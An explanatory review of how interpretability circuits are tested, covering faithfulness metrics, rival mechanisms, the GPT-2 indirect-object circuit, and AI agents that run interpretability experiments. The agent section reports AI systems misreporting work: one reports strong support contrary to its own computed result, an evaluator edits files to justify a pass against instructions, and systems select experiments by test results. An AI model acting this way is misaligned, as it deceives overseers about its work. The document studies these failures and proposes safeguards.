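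Running the same method on random networks would expose the problem, since they would score as well as the trained network, but it wouldn't show which algorithm the trained network uses. The proof no longer applies if the mapping is restricted to linear functions. However, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear search could miss. They know of no principled way to trade off a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. They found that a perfect fit needed less complex mappings as training progressed, so a mapping's complexity is informative and papers should report it with the accuracy.

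### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this with 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C". The researchers used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed, and ran three circuit searches for each set in each model.

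Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap as low as 0.37, but the connections specific to one band improved performance on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. If rare words used a separate mechanism, connections found only for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. The researchers also moved activations between runs with words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both runs used words from the same band.

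To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. The first token determined which rule applied. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

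This is good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but success on each other's inputs can't show that two circuits are the same mechanism. In the two-node network, A and B would each work perfectly on every input and still be separate pathways. The connections shared by the Pythia circuits are more persuasive evidence. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance, whereas the A-only and B-only circuits in the two-node network share no node. The connections common to all five conditions recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. The paper leaves open whether the models contain several independent pathways, which researchers could test by removing several circuits at once.

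### Coarse and fine descriptions

If circuits disagree about individual connections, a researcher might describe them more coarsely, as lists of heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that this can have drawbacks. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

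They asked whether circuits were consistent, meaning that the same parts recurred across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task more than ablating another task's circuit did. Each cell gives the results for two search methods.

| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
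|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

The coarse circuits were consistent but barely specific to each task. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Ablating them may damage a task only because the model needs them to work at all, which would reveal little about how it does that task. Li and Subramani also suggest that models may use the same general-purpose parts for different tasks, in which case the overlap is not a fault of the method.

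Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits describe the same mechanism. The circuits that the two search methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The year-completion team should therefore check that patching its four heads hurts year completion more than it hurts an unrelated task, such as subject-verb agreement.

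### Whether there has to be one answer

A realist about mechanisms holds that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should discover it. This view is compatible with non-identifiability, which means only that the evidence so far can't single out the algorithm. Realists therefore have especially good reason to look for better tests.

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation only has to let researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two circuits imply the same answer to every question a researcher has, there is no practical need to choose between them.

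Rival circuits are a problem because they usually lead to different predictions about something. An engineer who trusts the A-only circuit and wants to stop the two-node network from copying its input will remove A and find that the network still copies it. Explanations that agreed on every test can also lead to different predictions in untested conditions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position that is partly realist. Researchers may choose which questions an explanation has to answer, but how well each explanation answers them is then a matter of fact. If several do equally well, the researchers should report all of them. For the two-node network without forced values, that means reporting that either pathway would be enough.

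### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that interpretability researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists commonly do. Researchers would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what strategy supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions, test each important one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

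For the claim that the four heads carry the start year, the list might be:

- No other heads carry the start year as well.
- Patching doesn't switch on a pathway that is normally inactive.
- A change in the probability difference reflects a change in the year the heads carry, and not some other disturbance.

A high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of these assumptions. Lin and Liu examined ten papers, and none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight wholly or partly treated a score such as faithfulness as a substitute. One person coded the papers, which were chosen deliberately, so this shows that the gap exists but not how common it is. A follow-up with 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, which could hardly have contained any.

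Lin and Liu would require only papers that make causal claims to state their assumptions, which is their answer to critics who might say that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the methods of causal science. They are more concerned that authors will paste in boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. One way is to ask what mechanism would be at work if the assumption were false. For example, if "no other heads carry the start year" is false, at least one other head carries it, and the team can test for that.

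### A test on which the rivals disagree

Registration, holdout sets and new prompts protect against chance and selection. They can help decide between rival mechanisms only if the registered or held-out test is one on which the rivals make different predictions. The year-completion team therefore has to write down the rivals before it chooses its tests. Here are three:

- **One route:** the four heads carry both final digits of the start year, and no other heads do.
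- **Two routes:** the four heads carry both digits, but so does another group of heads. Each group suppresses endings up to the year it carries, so either is enough.
- **Decade only:** the four heads carry the decade, and other heads carry the last digit.

The next step is to work out what each rival mechanism predicts. The team has already registered tests A and B, and it considered test C as an extra. Test D is new. The percentages are invented.

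| Test | One route | Two routes | Decade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patch the other 140 heads from the 1901 version | 85% of performance kept | 85% kept | 80% kept |
| B: patch only the four heads from the 1901 version | 20% kept | 85% kept | 20% kept |
| C: in a 1943 sentence, give the four heads their outputs from a 1973 sentence | Endings 44 to 73 become unlikely | Same | Same |
| D: in a 1971 sentence, give the four heads their outputs from a 1978 sentence | Endings 72 to 78 become unlikely | Same | No change |

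All three mechanisms pass test A, the faithfulness test. The decade-only mechanism passes because patching the heads changes 1973 only to 1971, and both years call for nearly the same endings. Test B exposes a second route. Test C can't tell any of the three apart, although it sounds demanding. Its two years, 1943 and 1973, both end in 3, so it can't show whether the four heads carry the last digit. Test D changes only that digit.

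Before registering test D, the team has to check that the whole model distinguishes 1971 from 1978. Suppose endings 72 to 78 receive 40% of the probability in 1971 sentences and 10% in 1978 sentences. If the four heads carry the whole year, patching them should lower the figure from 40% to about 10%. If they carry only the decade, it should stay near 40%. The team could register that a result below 20% favours the whole year, a result above 30% favours the decade, and anything in between favours neither. If the unpatched figures were 40% and 37%, the two predictions would be almost the same, and the team would need a different pair of years.

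The team should also register what it will conclude from combinations of results. If 85% survives test B and test D changes nothing, none of the three mechanisms fits. A high score on test B is ambiguous, because the other heads might carry the year all the time or only take over when the four heads fail. To distinguish these cases, the team can compare the other heads' outputs with and without the patch. If the outputs hardly change, those heads were already carrying the year.

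The team still needs to register these tests and use new templates for them. Before running them on GPT-2 small, it could also try them on planted networks that contain each of the three mechanisms.

The team may be the wrong people to write the list of rivals, since they already believe in the four heads. They could ask an outside group for the most plausible mechanism that would pass tests A to C, or run a second search method and treat its circuit as a rival. The team can use the tests to choose only among the mechanisms on the list. If someone later proposes a fourth mechanism that passes every test, the team can look for an intervention that would give different results under the new mechanism and the surviving one, and run that intervention on the same network.

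## When an AI agent proposes and tests the hypotheses

An AI agent can now do much of the work that the year-completion team does by hand. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as code that patches an attention head. It reads results, writes a hypothesis, runs an experiment and revises the hypothesis, and it can repeat these steps many times before a person looks at the outcome.

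Having an AI agent propose and test hypotheses combines the problems described in the earlier sections. The agent forms its hypotheses after seeing results and often tests them on the data that suggested them. Its training data may also include the published answer, as a language model's may include benchmark questions.

### Predicting a neuron's activations

Before agents ran experiments, language models wrote descriptions of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They scored each description on how well it predicted the neuron's behaviour:

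1. GPT-4 reads texts marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A language model that sees only the description predicts the neuron's activations on other texts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The texts not used to write a neuron's description act as a holdout set for it. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them.

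Even a high score was weak evidence. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined about 1,800 neurons, the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own assessment. When a description implied that a neuron would activate, the neuron did so only 64% of the time. The paper also intervened on neurons and found that they had little or no effect on how the model used the concepts in their descriptions.

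Later systems made the method much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its pipeline, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this work. Newer scores often require the model to predict only whether a text or a highlighted word activates the feature, rather than a number for every token. Heap and colleagues used such a score and found that features from a random network could do as well as features from a trained one. Testing predictions on unseen text is still a useful way to reject bad descriptions, but a claim about mechanism also needs evidence from interventions.

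### An agent that explains circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent that chooses its own interventions (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. They give it 20 prompts and a circuit that others have already found, and it works out what each component does. It can patch activations, see which words a head attends to, and use the logit lens, which shows what the network would predict from one component's output alone.

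In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests more experiments. It stops when it concludes that it has proved one. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. At three to five hypotheses per round, it may write around 14 to 22 for each description it reports. Many are probably rewordings of earlier ones, but a reader who sees only the final description can't tell how many failed.

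The agent also writes new prompts. For example, it wrote a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client to find out whether one head responds only to people. This is sensible exploratory work, but a separate test is still necessary because the agent chose the sentence after seeing earlier results and also interpreted the new result.

When each extra version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, it is also easy to find an analysis that gives the desired answer. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one such experiment, which tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been shown. The effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative, depending on the version.

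### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six published circuit analyses. A second language model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's explanations and matched it to one of the experts' descriptions. The agent did fairly well, but so did a single call to Claude that received a fixed set of results and could not request more. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the score couldn't measure what they added. The score is crude, since one of the six circuits, the greater-than circuit, has only two expert descriptions to choose from, and random matching would be right about half the time.

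The expert descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In another circuit, the experts described 40 heads as fetching the correct object from a list, but one of those heads attended most to that object in only 2% of 500 examples. An agent that described these heads more accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

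Memorisation is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any results, it listed every published head in five of the circuit's six groups. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. Claude's reports gave little sign of memorisation. They never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still contained mistakes. Claude didn't recognise the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but it guessed a similar mechanism from a single example prompt.

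The researchers mixed shuffled values into the experimental results to test whether the agent used them at all. Accuracy on the indirect-object task hardly changed until shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent was using the results, since an agent that relied only on memory would have done equally well with entirely shuffled results.

The agent's resistance to moderate noise is harder to interpret, because it could come from careful analysis or from already knowing the answer. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the right name. With 60% noise, 36% stays on that name and 54% moves to a random word. The random word looks more important in any one prompt, but if each prompt is shuffled differently, only the right name recurs across prompts, so a careful agent could still identify it without knowing the answer beforehand.

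### Scoring without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't need expert descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and checked whether heads the agent had grouped together were more interchangeable than heads from different groups. The score runs from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and the experts' scored 0.02 to 0.21.

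The researchers suggest using this score to choose among several runs of an agent. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but its best one scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts' grouping. Some of that gain may be specific to the 40 prompts used to compute the score, so anyone who picks the best run should score it again on new prompts. The score tests only the grouping, so an agent could group two heads correctly and still misdescribe both.

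### What happens to refuted hypotheses

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the memorisation problem by using networks with planted circuits. They took 84 networks from *InterpBench*, left out the indirect-object task, and wrote down what each of the 163 circuit components does. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal with an intervention.

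If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE receives the failed claim as context and must explain why it failed before proposing another. It has three attempts per component and is instructed to count ambiguous results as refutations. In a case study on Llama 3 8B, the agent claimed that one head was the main route for the third number in a sum such as "A+B+C=". Ablating the head did no harm, so the agent proposed that it was a backup. It then ablated the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell further than when it ablated only those two. The second hypothesis came from the first result, but it made a new prediction that could have failed.

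If each false hypothesis had a 10% chance of passing its test, at least one of three would pass 27% of the time. HyVE also designs the tests and judges the results. If all three attempts fail, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. But the instructions for the final stages describe all the hypotheses as validated, so a summary could present the tentative explanation as a validated one. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

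They ran HyVE with four language models:

| Model | Component's type of role correct | Whole task described correctly | Code ran without error | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Run on the researchers' own hardware |

The three stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had more trouble designing and running tests. In one network, a head averaged information from all earlier positions equally, but an agent said the head attended mainly to positions containing the letter "x". Ablating the head would show that it matters, but not which description is right.

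A correct answer doesn't show that an agent tested anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code described the whole task correctly 76.7% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

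### Comparing the report with the code

Someone has to inspect the agent's work as well as its conclusions. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a second agent to do this. It reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the code, and tests whether the findings hold on new data or another model. During the replication it can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. The researchers tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by an AI agent and 10 by people. A project failed a check if it failed that check in any of three evaluations.

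| Check | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility check | Over 90% |
| At least one check of whether plan, results and conclusions fit together | 80% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical significance | 80% |
| Carries out every step of its plan | 23.3% |
| Justifies its main choices and conclusions | 23.3% |
| Reports effects of meaningful size | 6.7% |

The highest figures are less serious than they sound, because a project could fail on reproducibility if a block of code crashed before the agent fixed it or if the code repeated itself. But missing uncertainty estimates are a real weakness, found in all 20 of the agent's projects and 4 of the 10 human ones.

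One agent studied the indirect-object circuit and reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But its own code calculated that the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. A score of 0% would mean no preference between the two names, so the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong name, which the evaluator described as worse than random. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion and reported it despite the result. Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

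A reader could miss some errors even in a careful report. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit and the full model without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. The shortcut made the circuit look worse, so the agent wasn't selecting a flattering number, but another undisclosed shortcut might make a circuit look better than it is.

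The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 that the experts missed. Its judgements agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it couldn't run the code. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert checking it, so an outside test would be more convincing.

### Rules for the year-completion agent

Suppose the year-completion team gives its study to an agent, which may use the 200 search sentences and write any number of its own. The team and the custodian then need rules for four things.

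The program that runs the agent should record every prompt, tool call, result, hypothesis and crash, because an agent could leave things out of its own account. It must also record what people do, such as changing the instructions or restarting a disappointing run. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a language model to look for flaws such as selective reporting in AI-generated research. Its accuracy was 51% with only the final paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

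**Access to test data.** The custodian should keep the checking and final sentences on a computer that neither the agent nor any program that chooses among its runs can reach. Luo and colleagues found that two AI research systems did not train on test data but chose which experiments to report partly by their test results. Telling the agent not to look at the sentences isn't enough. In early trials, Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The agent should therefore have read-only copies of the model and scoring code.

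The custodian can't remove published findings from the agent's memory, but can measure their influence. Before the study, a separate copy of the agent should write down what it expects to find, without running any experiments. If the final explanation is no better than this guess, the experiments have added little. The custodian can also shuffle the numbering of the heads within each layer. GPT-2 small adds up the heads' outputs, so their order doesn't affect what it computes. A memorised head number, however, would be right only one time in 12. An agent could still guess the general mechanism, and testing for that requires a network with an unfamiliar mechanism.

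The agent can make at most ten submissions, the checking stage's existing limit, across all its runs combined. If none passes, it reports that it found no adequate set. If the team restarted the agent ten times and allowed ten new submissions each time, the risk of passing a set of heads that truly keeps only 65% of performance could rise from at most 14% to about 75%.

Researchers can use e-values when they run a series of tests on one hypothesis without fixing the number of tests in advance. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers multiply the e-values from successive tests, and under the null hypothesis the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is 1/(2√p). Three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01 give e-values of 5, 1 and 5. Their product is 25,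 which is above 20, so testing can stop. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) uses e-values for agents that try to refute a hypothesis by testing its consequences. The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to use fresh prompts in every test. If the agent changes the hypothesis, it has to start the product again.

Once the custodian has run the final test, someone else repeats the analysis from the plan and code without seeing the agent's report. If a language model grades the written explanation, it should also be given the results, because a model that has memorized the published circuit may give a high score to an explanation just for matching it.

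### Whether agents make good practice easier

A program can record everything an agent tries, whereas a human team rarely remembers every prompt it tried. An agent can also repeat a study cheaply, since ten complete runs on one task would cost less than $18 at Khan and colleagues' highest price. In Bai and colleagues' study, people took an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate a project, while the evaluating agent usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one. A team could therefore ask for a full log and an independent rerun before believing any result, which would be unreasonable to demand of most human studies.

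But a complete log of tool calls doesn't fully show why the agent reached its conclusion. For example, Claude used the indirect-object task's results without mentioning that it knew the circuit. Someone also has to read the long logs, and even with logs and code, Luo and colleagues' detector was wrong about a quarter of the time.

Rerunning an agent is an easy way to replicate a result, but it has a similar limit. Ten runs of one model share the same training, so they may all repeat a memorized answer or make the same mistake in designing a test. Newer models will probably write better code, but they will also be trained on more papers about circuits. Reruns are more informative when they use a different model, new prompts and a network whose mechanism nobody has published.

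## Judging a published claim: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Different teams have run most of these checks on one published circuit, over four years and in no planned order. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object.

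### The circuit and its 26 heads

Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in Mary's favour, over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

"Interpretability in the Wild" claims that the model finds the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. It attributes these three steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

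| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
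| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The circuit contains no MLPs, and Wang and colleagues left all of them running in their main tests. When they knocked out every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads pass along information about names, but the model cannot do the task without other parts.

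### What the search produced

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends along a chosen route. They first looked for heads that affected the output directly, then for heads that affected those, and so on back to the names. At each step they examined where the heads attended and proposed a role for them. The choice of heads and the first version of each role are therefore exploratory.

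Some choices were also arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They kept eight of these as backup name movers because each had an effect above 2%. A threshold of 1% or 3% could have changed the circuit's size.

"Interpretability in the Wild" uses three criteria to judge its circuit, the first of which is faithfulness. Replacing the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had three unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But the test sentences came from the same 15 templates as the sentences used to find the circuit, and the paper reports no holdout templates and no prediction registered in advance.

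The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the full model to respond similarly when the same heads are removed from both. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when the researchers searched for the worst case by removing heads one by one, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. Something outside the circuit must therefore matter a good deal to the task.

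A simpler circuit with half as many heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. It would have been the better choice if faithfulness had been the only criterion. But it did worse when the researchers removed heads at random or by group, which is the main evidence for including the other 13 heads.

For the third criterion, minimality, the researchers showed that each head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference once certain other heads were removed. They could choose a different set of other heads for each head they tested, so the test was easy to pass.

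### What the original study tested on new text

Wang and colleagues tested several roles on text they had not used to find the circuit. They ran the model on sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, where grammar and names could not help. Both previous token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model did. Two of the four induction heads and two of the three duplicate token heads also ranked near the top for their supposed behaviour. The third duplicate token head did not stand out. This is good evidence for six of the nine roles, because any of them could have failed the test.

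The researchers also used the proposed algorithm to predict a failure. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, it should struggle when both names occur twice. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence about John's gift. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the length of the prompt did not explain the errors. But the model still chose correctly in about three-quarters of the cases where both names were repeated, even though the three-step algorithm has no name left to output in those cases.

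Publication gave later teams some of the benefits of registration, because they could test heads they had not chosen themselves. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit to test a theory of ablation developed on other models, and points out that the heads' roles were settled before its own work began.

### How the knockout changes the score

The 87% depends on several analysis choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied how they measured it.

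| Change to the measurement | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Cut the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Fill in values from one other sentence, instead of an average | Lower |
| Replace outputs at every word, instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing the replacement values | Higher |
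| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The last change can alter the score substantially. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%. Scoring each sentence separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, the middle half of individual scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

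Some of these choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular words, so the matching test cuts connections at those words. That test gives a median well above 100%. A circuit that prefers "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does must be leaving out something that weakens the preference.

The question being tested depends on what replaces a component's output. Replacing outputs with their averages over similar sentences removes the identity of the names but keeps the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with zero removes both. The 87% therefore describes how the model chooses between names. A researcher who wants to know why it produces a name at all needs to replace outputs with zero, and will probably find a larger circuit.

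Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny compiled network that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection is essential if ablation replaces its value with zeros, but makes no difference if ablation replaces it with the value from another input. The network therefore has two correct circuits, one for each type of ablation. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail when judged against the circuit for the other type of ablation, but all three perfectly recovered the circuit that matched their own.

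In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had used the same procedure, so faithfulness scores from different papers are hard to compare. Mahale's multiverse analysis found that the choice of search method and settings also matters for the indirect-object circuit.

### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues tested the full model, but not the circuit, on sentences with both names repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on 200 prompts of each type. In one type they inserted "Mary was happy" before John's gift, and in another they also added "Mary sat on a bench". By their reading of the algorithm, the circuit should not clearly favor either name for the first type and should output "John" for the second, because "Mary" is the most repeated name there.

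| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit's score as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model found the task harder but still preferred "Mary". The circuit, which should have failed, was almost always right.

The circuit succeeded because of the knockout. In the original sentences only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes only the routes by which the second "John" reaches the duplicate token heads. To test the circuit, the researchers had to cut every other route, including the one from the second "Mary". The circuit could then detect only the repetition of the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the subject's second appearance. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the two repeated names,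 but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John".

More sentences from the original templates could never have exposed this problem, because none of them repeats the other name.

Nainani and colleagues then restored the routes from the repeated "Mary". They added 10 connections to the original 110 for the first type of prompt and 20 for the second, which brought faithfulness to about 77% and 78%. They chose which routes to restore partly by looking at these scores, so the percentages are not an independent test. But a fresh search by path patching pointed to the same routes and the same 26 heads.

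The claim about which heads are involved therefore holds up better than the claim about the algorithm. The heads seem to suppress both repeated names to some degree, but the model still usually predicts "Mary". It did better when "Mary" came first. Nainani and colleagues trace this to a previous token head that attends much more to whichever name appears first, a preference the three-step algorithm doesn't include.

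### Random circuits and three strict tests

The same heads turn up on new prompts, but that doesn't show whether the circuit is complete or has unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues tested whether six published circuits have three properties of an ideal circuit. Two of the six circuits come from compiled networks, so the correct circuits for those networks are known.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a random input. The circuit fails if the evidence shows that it does better on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's. If it is related, the remainder still has some information about the task. The minimality test removes each of the circuit's connections in turn. For comparison, it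 also adds random paths to the circuit and removes a connection from one of them, which should hardly matter. The circuit fails if the effect of removing any of its own connections is too small to distinguish from the effect of removing a random one.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Counting the share of "x" | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
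| Completing repeated text | Small, two layers | Fail (wins 3%) | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| Completing notes on Python code | Small, four layers | Fail (wins 10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Disputed |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail (wins 24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail (wins 7%) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |

The caption of the paper's results table says that a tick means the test rejected the null hypothesis, but a tick must mean a pass. In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so by the caption's definition the compiled circuits would have failed all three, yet the text says they did well. The repeated-text circuit also has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.67, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis. The disputed entry is a separate inconsistency. The main text says the Python circuit passed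 the minimality test, but the appendix says it did not.

Failing such strict tests is weaker evidence against a circuit than it may seem. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model did better, not by how much, so a circuit that was always slightly worse would fail completely. The independence test can detect a trivial connection if there is enough data and miss a real one if there is too little. The repeated-text circuit passed, but its dataset had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

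Comparisons with random circuits are easier to interpret. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, whether the random circuit was drawn from the whole model or only from the part outside the indirect-object circuit, so it is clearly not a random subnetwork. But Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its connections with little loss of faithfulness, so it contains parts that the task hardly needs.

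The researchers found that replacing the whole model's activations with values from another sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, even though the model includes the circuit. This happened for both GPT-2 circuits, but not when the replacement values were zeros. A large effect from removing any circuit may therefore partly reflect the replacement sentences.

### A direction that changes the answer but isn't normally used

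Researchers can misidentify where a circuit stores a piece of information even when the circuit does far better than random ones. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mainly carry information about which position the name movers should avoid. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99 when they reversed this position signal, and to 2.45 when they scrambled only the identity of the repeated name.

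In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for the position signal more precisely. They searched automatically for a single direction, or weighted combination of activation values, that when patched would make the model choose the wrong name. They ran this search both in the MLP in layer 8, which according to Wang and colleagues contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

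| What they patched | Average fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

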